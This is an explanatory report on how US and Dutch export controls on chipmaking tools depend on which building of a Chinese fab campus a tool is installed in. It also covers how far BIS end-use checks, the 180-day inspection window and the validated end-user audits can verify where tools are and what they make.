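# Verifying where chipmaking tools are installed inside Chinese fab campuses

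## Why the building a tool stands in matters under US rules

Governments use export controls on chipmaking equipment to decide who may buy the machines that make computer chips. The United States has applied them to China on a large scale since October 2022. Its stated aim is to slow Chinese production of advanced chips for weapons, surveillance and artificial intelligence without unduly disrupting ordinary trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. Some restrictions cover all of China, while others depend on the individual factory. A company may therefore be free to ship a machine to one building but need a licence, which BIS will probably refuse, to ship the same machine to the building next door.

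### Fabs, tools and one scanner

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The work takes place in a cleanroom, where the air is heavily filtered because a stray particle can ruin a circuit. Engineers call the machines inside it tools. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, a lithography scanner projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etcher cuts that pattern into the film. Other tools clean, heat or inspect the wafer, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. A finished wafer has been through hundreds of these steps. Large chipmakers often put several fabs on one campus, built years apart and running different generations of technology.

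The industry names those generations by node, such as 28 nm, 14 nm and 7 nm. The number once matched a dimension on the chip but is now mostly a label, with smaller numbers meaning denser circuits. US rules set the threshold for processors at 16/14 nm. Production lines at or below that level count as advanced, and those above it as mature.

Most chipmaking tools are not specific to one node. Even a 7 nm chip has coarse upper layers of wiring, and wafers of every generation need cleaning and heating. The drafting history of the US rules shows how hard it is to describe only advanced equipment. When BIS first listed certain metal-deposition tools in 2022, one company objected that fabs had used equipment matching that description at the 65 nm node for more than a decade. BIS agreed and dropped the entry, as it explained in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the October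 rule that shaped much of the present scheme.

The NXT:1980i, a scanner from the Dutch company ASML, is the best-known tool with a foot in both camps. It prints with ultraviolet light of 193 nm, through a film of water that sharpens the image. The finest repeating lines that such a machine can print in one exposure follow from a standard formula:

half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

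Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and the numerical aperture (1.35 here) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. For a single exposure, k cannot fall below 0.25, so the smallest half-pitch it can print is 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35, or about 36 nm. Despite its name, a 28 nm chip doesn't need a half-pitch smaller than that. A 7 nm chip has lines with a half-pitch of roughly 20 nm, which is too fine for a single exposure.

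Chipmakers use multiple patterning to make features finer than a single exposure can print. They split a dense pattern over several exposures, or use extra deposition and etching steps to multiply the lines that the scanner has printed. Each pass has to align almost exactly with the last, and the alignment error is called overlay. ASML's specification for the 1980i is about 1.6 nm when the same wafer table is used throughout, which is accurate enough for this. Multiple patterning is slow and wastes wafers, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made its first 7 nm generation with immersion scanners of this kind. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, later reached 7 nm without the newer extreme-ultraviolet machines, which China has never been able to buy. A commenter on the 2022 rules told BIS that double patterning lets equipment intended for larger features produce smaller ones. Whether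 a 1980i is a mature tool or an advanced one therefore depends on the fab that uses it, and the model number is not enough to tell.

### What counts as advanced

The October 2023 rule sets a separate threshold for each of three kinds of chip.

| Chip | Function | Advanced if |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Processing | It uses non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, or a node of 16/14 nm or less |
| NAND | Long-term storage | It has 128 layers or more |
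| DRAM | Working memory | Originally, a half-pitch of 18 nm or less; since December 2024, tests of cell area and density |

The DRAM test has changed twice. Under the original version, a manufacturer calculated half-pitch by dividing the memory cell's area by a factor of 8, 6 or 4, depending on the cell's layout, and taking the square root. That factor weakened the test, because a company could adopt a more compact layout, or stack memory vertically, and fit in far more data without its half-pitch ever reaching 18 nm. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore replaced half-pitch with a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. For the layout with a factor of 6, the new area limit is nearly the same as the old one, since 6 × 18² is 1,944 square nanometres,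 or 0.001944 square micrometres.

Six weeks later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the figures to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, and added a test based on the number of vertical connections through the chip. In the same layout, the new cell area corresponds to a half-pitch of nearly 21 nm. A DRAM fab with a cell of, say, 0.0022 square micrometres therefore went from mature to advanced in January 2025, even if its equipment stayed the same.

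### The layers of control

Countrywide controls are the simplest to apply. BIS publishes technical descriptions of particular tools, and a seller needs a licence to send a matching tool to any buyer anywhere in China. The tools described in the October 2023 rule include etchers that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon (a step in making the newest transistors) and scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. BIS says the tools it added that month are, with limited exceptions, useful only for advanced logic. The building can still affect the licensing decision, because BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence for an advanced fab but weighs the application case by case if the fab-specific rule would not apply to the destination.

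That fab-specific rule, section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations, instead depends on where an item will be used. A seller needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even screws and tubing, if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to develop or make chips at a facility in China where production of advanced chips occurs. A spare part for a 28 nm line therefore needs a licence if a 14 nm line shares the building. A seller of semiconductor tools or materials who cannot tell whether a Chinese fab makes advanced chips also needs a licence, so the rule relies a good deal on what sellers ask and what buyers tell them. BIS presumes refusal here as well, but leans towards approval for fabs whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, and for items that a foreign supplier could replace. The rule does not cover packaging and testing of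 finished chips as long as they do not change the chip's technology level.

The rules also restrict people. Under section 744.6, Americans and American companies need a licence to ship, install or service even wholly foreign equipment at an advanced facility of a Chinese-owned company, or to help someone else ship it there. In 2023 BIS exempted individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, including the Netherlands, as long as no Chinese company holds a majority stake in the employer. An American engineer can therefore do work for ASML that would need a licence if done for a Chinese toolmaker. The exemption does not cover American companies themselves.

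The Entity List adds restrictions on named organisations. Exports to a listed organisation need a licence that BIS often refuses, in some cases whatever the organisation makes. In December 2024 BIS added a category to the list, Footnote 5, for companies that are or could become involved in advanced chip production. For those companies, US jurisdiction extends to many foreign-made tools, on the reasoning that practically every tool contains a chip and practically every chip was made using at least one American machine.

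One listed company received an exception for fabs that were not making advanced chips. Its suppliers may send it certain older equipment if they notify BIS 45 days before shipment, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the equipment is not producing advanced chips. BIS expected 306 installation reports and 102 confirmations a year. Unlike most export rules, this one creates an ongoing record of where tools are installed, although the reports come from suppliers rather than inspectors.

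### What a "facility" is

The fab-specific rule applies to a facility, so its reach depends on where one facility ends and the next begins. When asked about a campus with 14 nm work in one building and 28 nm work in another, BIS cited the definition in section 772.1 of the regulations and answered that "each building is considered to be a separate facility". The control therefore covers the whole of any building that houses both advanced and mature lines. If the lines are in different buildings at the same address, under the same legal entity, the seller has to take enough care to be sure that its goods are only for the unrestricted building.

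The October 2023 rule confirmed that "facilities" means buildings by adding "(i.e., buildings)" after the word. It also ruled out a narrower reading. Some companies had taken the original phrase, "semiconductor fabrication facility", to mean only the cleanroom or the production floor. BIS changed the phrase to a facility where "production" occurs, a term the regulations define to include every stage of manufacture. The change extended the rule to research fabs that make advanced chips in small numbers, but not to buildings where engineers only design or develop chips. Under this wording, a building where only a few of the main manufacturing steps on advanced wafers take place would seem to count as an advanced facility, even if the wafers were started and finished elsewhere.

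In December 2024, BIS addressed campuses where wafers can travel between buildings by adding a warning sign to the list that sellers must heed. If two buildings have a physical link that allows production to run across both, such as a wafer bridge, and one of them makes advanced chips, BIS treats them as a single facility. A seller who believes the second building is separate can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. Until the seller has one, the mature building is treated as advanced too.

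Drawing the line at a building makes sense because it spares mature production, as intended, and because outsiders can see and count buildings. A control on whole companies would catch far more trade in older technology, and a control on individual production lines would be even harder to check. But owners can rearrange their buildings. Companies asked BIS to publish a list of the fabs that make advanced chips. BIS replied that it would name organisations on the Entity List where it could, and that sellers would have to research the rest themselves. There is therefore no official public list of which buildings make advanced chips.

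US rules cover a "transfer (in-country)", which BIS defines as a change in the end use or end user of an item within one country. Moving a scanner from a warehouse into the fab that was always going to receive it is not a transfer. Moving it from a company's 28 nm building to its 7 nm building would be, because the use changes even though the owner does not. The regulations require a licence for that move, but the machine does not pass through customs, so the move does not leave the sort of trace an export does. When a commenter doubted that Washington could control what happened to equipment once it was in China, BIS acknowledged that such transfers were "a concern" and pointed to the licence requirements already in force.

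### Who licenses the 1980i

The 1980i is a Dutch product, and US rules ordinarily don't apply to a foreign machine bound for China if American content makes up no more than a quarter of its value. In October 2023 BIS removed that allowance for scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, a range that includes the 1980i, if the machine was destined for advanced logic production and the country it came from had no control of its own on such machines. For about a year, whether the 1980i was controlled therefore depended almost entirely on the fab it was going to. ASML needed Washington's permission to ship one to an advanced Chinese fab but could ship an identical machine to a mature fab without anyone's permission.

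In September 2024 the Dutch government added the 1980i and the older 1970i to its own export control list. ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch authorities for licences for these models, instead of the American ones. The United States stepped back under the terms of its own rule, and the Dutch government has been the licensing authority since. Sales to mature fabs now need a licence too, which the Dutch government considers case by case. The building a tool is going to therefore no longer determines whether a licence is needed, but Dutch officials take it into account when deciding whether to grant one.

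The Dutch government decides on the original sale of the scanner, but US rules cover some of the ways it could later end up in the wrong place. American-made parts remain under US jurisdiction, and ASML makes the light sources for scanners like this one in San Diego. A replacement light source for an advanced building needs a US licence no matter who approved the scanner. The December 2024 rule also requires a US licence if a scanner of this class is later transferred to a Footnote 5 company inside China.

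### Owners and affiliates

Chinese chip groups commonly set up a separate company for each fab, and the Entity List has traditionally applied only to the organisations it names. A listed parent could therefore have an unlisted subsidiary running a fab nearby and buying tools in its own name. At the end of September 2025, BIS moved to close this gap with what is known as the Affiliates Rule or 50% rule. It extended the restrictions on listed companies to any business at least 50 per cent owned by one or more of them.

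The Affiliates Rule was in operation for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Shortly before that year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the two governments. As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. This is awkward for sellers, because a tool ordered now for an unlisted subsidiary may be ready to ship after the rule has returned. While the suspension lasts, majority ownership by a listed company does not by itself put a fab under the parent's restrictions, though the fab-specific rule still applies to it as it does to any other fab.

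BIS's most recent chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its changes, which concern data centres, exports of AI chips and the checks that chip manufacturers make on their customers. None of these changes stops tools from being controlled building by building. Countrywide bans on more types of equipment would make the building matter much less, but they are still proposals.

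### Three questions about one machine

Suppose a Chinese company has bought a 1980i scanner for a 28 nm fab, and an outsider wants to know whether it has kept to the terms. The outsider needs to find out where the scanner is, who controls it and what it is making. Someone standing in front of the machine could confirm its location in a minute by reading the serial number. Establishing who controls it requires company registers, leases and contracts, because an unlisted subsidiary may own the building while a listed parent makes the decisions. What the scanner makes depends on the masks and instructions loaded into it, which can change from one shift to the next without any modification to the machine.

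An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. The scanner might be in the building that the buyer declared but be printing the finest layers of 7 nm wafers brought in from the building next door. It might also have been moved to the other side of the campus, where it is lawfully making 28 nm chips.

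## Inspections by US export control officers in China

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stations export control officers at embassies and consulates. They visit foreign companies to check whether American goods have arrived and how the companies are using them, and in principle they can read a tool's serial number on site. BIS calls these visits end-use checks. They include pre-license checks, which test whether a buyer is genuine before an export, and post-shipment verifications, which follow delivery. In the year to September 2025, 1,786 of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed worldwide were post-shipment verifications, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

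Officers may check any item under US jurisdiction, even one that needed no licence, according to the Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide*. This matters for fab-specific controls because a seller can often ship a tool to a mature fab without a licence, which leaves BIS with no application describing the building. But US officers ordinarily have no standing to check items outside US jurisdiction, such as a new 1980i scanner exported from the Netherlands to a mature fab under a Dutch licence. They could still check an American etcher in the same cleanroom, or a replacement light source from San Diego, and checking the light source would take them to the scanner it serves.

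### From a shipping record to a rating

Checks begin with BIS analysts, known as export compliance specialists, who look through shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for shipments that seem risky. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General examined their methods in *Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026). The specialists searched millions of records largely by hand, and a senior BIS official likened the task to "finding a needle in a haystack". One looked for shipments that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. The audit concerned Russia and Belarus, but BIS manages its checks in China through the same case database.

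Once a supervisor has approved the choice, the specialist asks the exporter for paperwork, including any licence and its conditions, the invoice or purchase order, the bill of lading, and a technical description or photographs of the product. The officer uses them to work out what to look for and where. The papers may not be precise enough to locate a tool on a fab campus, because an invoice can give the company's address without naming the building.

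The specialist and the officer then arrange the visit with the company and, where necessary, with its government. In China the request goes to the Ministry of Commerce, and the officer cannot visit until the Chinese side agrees. On site, the officer tries to find out whether the goods are there, whether the company can account for the whole shipment, and whether it is using the equipment as declared. In its guidelines, BIS also told officials to watch for evasive answers, according to *Export Controls* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Afterwards the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

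| Rating | Meaning | Hypothetical example at a fab | What BIS should do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The company is using the item in line with the licence and the rules | The etcher is on a 28 nm line in the declared building | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of unauthorised use, diversion or another violation | The etcher is in the advanced building next door | Add the company to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
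| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | The company refuses to open the cleanroom | Add the company to the watch list and consider it for the public Unverified List |

About a quarter of checks worldwide end in an unfavorable or unverified rating, BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations for its staff report *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). Neither rating is a penalty. If a company is on the watch list, licensing staff examine its next application more closely. A lead from a check may or may not grow into a case, and the visiting official cannot pursue it on the spot, because American agents may not conduct investigations during a post-shipment verification abroad. In the early 2000s, Commerce officials told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had started with one of these checks.

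### A window of 180 days

China has long restricted these inspections. When GAO staff visited in 2003, the Chinese government required US officials to follow a set protocol and, according to those officials, limited the number of checks each year. Hong Kong did not ask for advance notice.

In April 2004 the US and Chinese commerce ministries reached an end-use visit understanding. The Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) announced that the understanding established procedures for visits involving "controlled dual-use items", meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, but did not describe the procedures. It is therefore unclear whether China must consider a request about a tool that needed no licence. That October Kenneth Juster, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told reporters that visits were going ahead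 without resistance and that the teams had found no diversions, according to USINFO (2004), a US government news service. A BIS statement (2006) described the understanding as an exchange of letters and called its "full implementation" essential, which suggests that the two sides had not yet fully implemented it.

The clearest public account of the terms is a report that Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in December 2023. In most countries, American officers have broad discretion to check an item for up to five years after shipment. In China, they need the government's approval and must do the check within 180 days, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win-At-All-Costs Approach*. The agreement also allows only one full-time export control officer to work in China, as the law firm Baker McKenzie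 noted in *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*.

McCaul was campaigning for much tighter controls, and in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) he accused the bureau of letting American technology flow almost freely to companies under Communist Party control. His judgements of BIS therefore call for some caution, but the terms of the agreement are matters of fact. The five-year figure is also consistent with the inspector general's finding that one specialist was searching five years back for shipments that might reach Russia.

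Suppose an American company ships an etcher on 2 March 2026 to a Chinese chipmaker with a 28 nm fab in Building A and a 7 nm fab in Building B. The export papers list Building A as the destination. BIS picks the shipment to check in April and sends its request to Beijing in May. On 16 June an officer visits Building A, matches the etcher's serial number to the paperwork and recommends a favorable rating. The 180 days from shipment run out on 29 August. On 12 October the chipmaker moves the etcher to Building B.

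The move is an unlicensed in-country transfer, but the agreement no longer allows BIS to ask to see the machine. If the fab were in a country where the five-year period applied, an officer could go back at any time until March 2031. In China, the favorable rating stays on file. It accurately records where the etcher was on 16 June but does not cover its location in October.

The chipmaker will probably keep buying American parts, and each new shipment should start its own 180-day period. An officer who came to Building A to check a pump might notice an empty space where the etcher had been, but only by luck, because the visit would be about the pump.

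An inspection can also come too early. Large tools take weeks or months to install and test, so the officer may find the machine in crates or running trial wafers. The officer can then confirm that the tool was delivered, but not what it will make.

The short window also excludes most existing equipment. On 5 December 2026, it covers only items shipped since about 8 June. Chinese fabs installed most of their American tools long before then, so these terms give BIS no right to check where those tools are now.

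### Two years without a visit

Kevin Kurland, a senior enforcement official at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a Senate subcommittee in written testimony that before October 2022 China "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years".

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a policy that gave Beijing a reason to stop holding up checks on Chinese companies. If the host government's inaction still prevented a check 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS would start to put the company on the Unverified List, which names businesses whose legitimacy it could not confirm. After another 60 days it would add the company to the much more restrictive Entity List. The law-firm alert *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* describes both steps. A rule issued alongside the policy (Bureau of Industry and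 Security, 2022) made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a ground for adding a company to the Entity List, so a company could lose its American suppliers even if it had not refused a check itself.

BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List and removed nine on the day it announced the policy, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. One of the 31 was YMTC, a memory chip maker, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy; Adds YMTC, 30 Additional Chinese Entities* (2022). For parties already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately and would end on 6 December.

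China began to schedule visits. By mid-2023, BIS had completed more than 90 checks there in seven months, its enforcement chief Matthew Axelrod told senators (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*). Kurland put the total for the policy's first year at over 130 (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*). BIS removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after confirming they were genuine. The first companies it moved to the Entity List under the policy were nine Russian firms, LexBlog reported.

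The timing makes it likely that the threat worked, and both officials credited it. Such a threat should work best on a company that is not yet on the Entity List and buys a lot from the United States, such as an independent mature fab. A company already on the list, such as SMIC, has less to lose, although for years SMIC still received many licences that BIS could have withheld. BIS states in its annual report that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, most of them for SMIC and Huawei. From April to December 2025, BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies of any nationality. Granting these companies fewer licences leaves BIS with less to threaten to take away.

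The policy also did not change the 180-day limit. China agreed to more visits, but BIS did not gain the right to return later. Neither Axelrod nor Kurland said how many of the checks were at fabs.

### What the inspector general found in 2026

The fullest figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Enforcement Efforts to Combat China's Military-Civilian Fusion Strategy* (2026), published on 23 June. The auditors took from BIS's database all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for exports to China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024. They interviewed BIS staff and compared the records with the bureau's deadlines and follow-up rules. They did not examine how BIS chooses its targets, which the Russia audit had covered.

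| Fiscal year (from 1 October) | Post-shipment verifications | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Exports per verification (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 million | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 million | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 million | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 million | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 million | 10,300 |
| All five years | 642 | 9.35 million | 14,600 |

The table shows 146 verifications in fiscal 2021 and 2022 combined, although officials testified that China was allowing none at the time. Many of these were probably in Hong Kong, which the audit counts together with the mainland. BIS has an officer in Hong Kong and, at least in 2003, could carry out checks there without telling the local authorities. The auditors also counted verifications once BIS approved them, so the 146 may include mainland visits that BIS postponed or never made.

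Fiscal 2023 began six days before the new policy, so it is a good match for Kurland's figure. The audit lists 238 verifications for that year, and Kurland reported over 130 checks in China. The difference suggests that Hong Kong accounted for roughly 100 of the 238, though the counts are not strictly comparable because Kurland counted completed checks and may have included some made before shipment. The split matters for fabs because Hong Kong is a trading and shipping centre with very little chip manufacturing, so checks there reveal almost nothing about which building on a mainland campus holds a tool.

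Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in the database. Officers had never carried out 23 of these. In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows ten days for this after a favorable check and five days after any other. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and two for more than four years.

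Because of these delays, specialists in five cases had not opened the investigative lead that the guidance requires, and in 13 cases they had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the watch list. A company could therefore fail a check and apply for another licence without triggering the closer review that should have followed. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The database cannot send reminders, so supervisors must open records one at a time to see which are overdue. The inspector general had already reported in 2020 that some checks stayed open for years.

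BIS had the auditors black out the descriptions of the items in the 23 missed checks, but the prices are still visible. The items were worth $1,750,091 in total, and the most valuable category came to $664,000 across two checks. A new production etcher or deposition tool typically costs millions of dollars, so probably few of the missed checks, if any, concerned one. Parts, used machines and laboratory instruments would fit these prices better, and the items may have had nothing to do with chips.

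The inspector general concluded that BIS had not done enough to enforce the controls on China and Hong Kong. The auditors recommended that supervisors track every verification through to closure and report regularly to the assistant secretary in charge of enforcement, and BIS accepted both recommendations. BIS objected to the wording of the conclusion because checks are only one part of enforcement, and blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses. The auditors replied that checks are BIS's main way of verifying that a buyer has not diverted an item.

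BIS's objection to the wording is reasonable, because the auditors examined whether staff completed and followed up their checks, which is a narrower question than whether the controls work. The auditors also did not publish how many of the 642 checks ended in each rating, so the audit does not show how often officers in China find something wrong. But BIS's objection does not address the cases in which an officer visited and the result was left unused in the database.

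### Why the ratio says little about tools

Over the five years, BIS approved 642 verifications against 9,349,553 exports, or about 0.007 per cent. This ratio is a poor measure of how closely BIS watches chipmaking tools, because the auditors counted every recorded export to China and Hong Kong, including goods that nobody would think of inspecting. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the inspector general's Russia audit, arguing that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that an agricultural shipment does not call for a national security check.

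The inspection rate depends heavily on what the checks are compared with. GAO compared them with approved licences and found that officials completed 428 checks in fiscal 2000 to 2002, equal to about 6 per cent of the 7,680 licences for China, India, Russia and other "countries of concern". The rate could also be measured against the number of tools shipped. In a hypothetical case where American companies sent 500 controlled-class tools to Chinese fabs in fiscal 2024 and officers inspected 50 of them, the officers would have seen 10 per cent of the tools, but their checks would have covered less than 0.003 per cent of exports.

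The audit also does not show how many of the 642 verifications concerned chipmaking tools. They could have involved anything from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. The relevant measure of coverage is the share of delivered chipmaking tools that officers saw inside fabs, but the public totals include neither the number seen nor the number delivered.

Members of Congress may soon know more about end-use checks. A recent law requires yearly reports to Congress on licence applications involving listed companies, including the date, location and result of any check. Everything in the reports except the aggregate statistics is confidential, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*.

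### How many officers there are

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that BIS had 11 export control officers in nine places at the end of 2024, including mainland China and Hong Kong. If the limit in McCaul's report still applies, only one of them works full-time on the mainland. The Commerce Department's guide for exporters lists "Export Control Officers" in Beijing with two telephone numbers, but this is weak evidence of a second post.

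The workload is heavy for one officer. Carrying out 130 checks in a year would mean completing one about every two working days, as well as travelling and writing reports. That pace appears to be normal at BIS. Officers carried out about 88 per cent of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, or nearly 150 each if there were still 11 of them. BIS also sends pairs of agents from the United States to countries that no officer covers. They usually complete 25 to 30 checks in a week, or five or six a day, which can't leave much time to study a production line.

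Language also constrains inspections. A former BIS official told House committee staff that the bureau had only one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there.

Congress recently funded more officers, and BIS reports "a major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026. BIS's annual report does not break down staff or checks by country, so it is unclear how much of this increase has reached China. Under the terms McCaul described, BIS would need Beijing's consent to station a second full-time officer there, whatever its budget.

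### Inside a working cleanroom

An officer who does get into the cleanroom can quickly read the tool's model and serial number from its nameplate. Connected gas, power and exhaust lines show that the fab has installed the tool rather than just stored it. The officer can also note which building the tool is in, count the other machines from the same shipment, and perhaps see whether an overhead track leads towards the building next door.

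A company would find it fairly hard to fake a tool's location. It knows about the visit in advance because the ministry has to approve it, but large tools are heavy and delicate. To move one back to the declared building for an inspection, the company would have to disconnect, reinstall and recalibrate it, then do the same again afterwards, and few fabs would accept the lost production.

What the tool makes is much easier to hide. The features on an advanced chip are far smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so inspectors can't tell a 7 nm wafer from a 28 nm one by its finest lines with the naked eye. Modern fabs also move wafers in closed carriers. A fab can change a tool's instructions, called recipes, between shifts, so a company with a few days' notice could schedule only 28 nm wafers during the visit.

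To check what a tool is producing, an officer would need production logs, recipes, masks or wafer measurements, and would have to know how to interpret them. Chipmakers guard such records closely. BIS has previously attached licence conditions that limit the size of the features a tool may produce, and only this kind of evidence can verify compliance. Yet more than three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had received no training in electronics.

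BIS has sent specialists at least once. In February 2003, a team of engineers from the Commerce and Defense departments spent a day learning about the chipmaking tools covered by one licence and how to check whether the buyer was meeting its conditions. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied. The case shows that China has admitted technical experts to a site with chipmaking equipment, but GAO did not record what they looked at, so the strength of their evidence is unclear.

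A favorable rating may also rest on weak evidence. In GAO's sample of 428 checks, officials gave 62 favorable ratings without anyone having seen the item. They carried out 104 of the checks at the importer's premises instead of the user's, and rated 57 of those favorable. If a trading company had bought a tool for a fab, visiting the trading company would not show which building the tool was in. These figures are more than 20 years old, and BIS introduced extra technical training in late 2003. But record-keeping was still poor in the recent Russia audit. Of the 157 checks reviewed, 111 lacked supporting documents in the database, and for seven of those, staff could not find any documents, even the trip report. Without photographs or a note of the serial number, nobody can later confirm which machine the officer saw.

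The officer's authority is also narrow. A check concerns a particular transaction, so an officer who finds an empty space in Building A can report the tool as missing but has no general right to search Building B. Regular access to the whole site and its records would allow a much better test. Foreign-owned fabs in China agreed to something closer to that under the validated end user programme, in return for easier supplies. The US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* reports that the Chinese government at first objected to the programme's on-site audits and agreed to them only in early 2009.

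## Foreign-owned fabs that accepted inspection

The validated end-user programme is the closest the United States has come to continuing access to fabs in China. BIS created it in June 2007 for buyers with a record of using American goods for civilian purposes. A single approval covered a list of items and addresses, and allowed suppliers to ship to the fab without individual licences. In return, the fab kept records and agreed in writing to let American officials review them on site. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix supplied their fabs in China on these terms until the end of 2025, when BIS withdrew the approvals.

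### The terms of the bargain

An applicant gives BIS the address of every place where it will use the items and describes its owners, its ties to governments or armed forces, and its record-keeping system. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments must then vote unanimously to approve the company, but a majority can later remove it.

An approved company may use an item at its own facility, consume it, or pass it on with BIS's permission. Companies that re-export items to the fab from third countries must report the address, quantity, value and control classification every year. The fab doesn't have to file regular reports, but it must produce its records when BIS asks. Each approved company also receives a confidential letter, which may limit the kinds of chips it can make with the equipment, according to GAO. The conditions of approval could therefore cover what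 a tool was used to make as well as where it was installed.

BIS planned to review each company every six months, using public data, the company's own reports and intelligence assessments. Once shipments began, it would also use export records. The results would help officials decide whether to visit, so on-site reviews were discretionary and a fab could go years without one.

BIS specified some approved addresses more precisely than others. It listed the chip designer AMD's Shanghai premises by building number: 33 (Unit 1), 46, 47, 48 and 49. For Samsung's fab in Xi'an it gave only a street address, and for SK Hynix's fab in Wuxi only a lot in an industrial zone. If several buildings share an address, entries like these two do not tie a tool to a particular building. This mattered little at Xi'an and Wuxi, where BIS had approved the owner's memory production at the whole address. On a campus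 with one approved building and one forbidden building, BIS would need to identify the buildings individually, as it did for AMD.

### What GAO found in 2008

GAO examined the programme's first year, focusing on chipmaking equipment. Its auditors interviewed officials in Washington and Beijing and visited the three companies approved to receive such equipment or materials: the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong NEC, and the Chinese arm of the American toolmaker Applied Materials.

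BIS approved its first five companies in October 2007 without an agreement with Beijing on visits. That same month, China's Ministry of Commerce barred companies from hosting foreign officials for export control interviews or investigations without its permission, so the five companies could not grant the access they had promised on their own.

As a stopgap, BIS turned to the 2004 understanding on ordinary end-use checks. Visits under that understanding depended on End-User Statements, which the Chinese ministry issues for shipments. The new programme did not require these statements, so in April 2008 BIS asked the five companies to obtain them voluntarily. One company told GAO that some of its suppliers had kept using their existing licences to avoid the extra paperwork. By June, only one of the three companies had received any chipmaking equipment or materials under the programme. BIS had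 requested one on-site review, which the two governments agreed to postpone. The BIS officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for conducting one.

GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the programme in China until it had both an agreement and procedures. Christopher Wall, the assistant secretary responsible, replied for Commerce that the 2004 understanding already covered every export control inspection in China and that a new agreement would only spare companies the paperwork. He added that general procedures existed and that BIS would tailor its guidance to each company. GAO amended its report to acknowledge the stopgap but kept its recommendation.

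Commerce was right that it might gain access, since a senior Chinese official had told GAO in March that reviews could be done under either the 2004 terms or a new agreement. But the 2004 terms allowed only physical checks that items were in the right place and in approved use, according to the trade newsletter WTTL's *VEU Deal with Chinese Could Clear Five More Applications* (2009). The programme relied on reviews of records, which were meant to be more comprehensive. Wall's answer therefore showed that BIS might get into a fab, but not that it could do the records review the fab had agreed to.

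### The 2009 agreement on audits

In December, BIS (2008) stated publicly that it had recently carried out checks in China under the existing framework but was considering suspending the programme. WTTL reported that BIS was also using the threat of suspension in its talks with Beijing. On 12 January 2009, Wall signed an agreement in Beijing that allowed BIS to audit the companies' compliance records and interview their employees.

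Both powers would help an officer locate tools. The officer could use the fab's records to check how many etchers the company had received, where each one went and whether any had moved. Interviews would make it harder to keep false books, because several employees would have to give the same account.

The agreement is classified. GAO closed both of its recommendations after Commerce officials said on-site reviews had begun, but it did not report how many there were or what they found. Beijing also kept a role. Under BIS's *Addition to the List of Validated End-Users*, a rule issued after the agreement, BIS would inform the Chinese ministry whenever BIS thought a review was warranted. There is good evidence that China accepted audits in principle, but no public case in which an audit found a misplaced tool or cleared a fab of suspicion.

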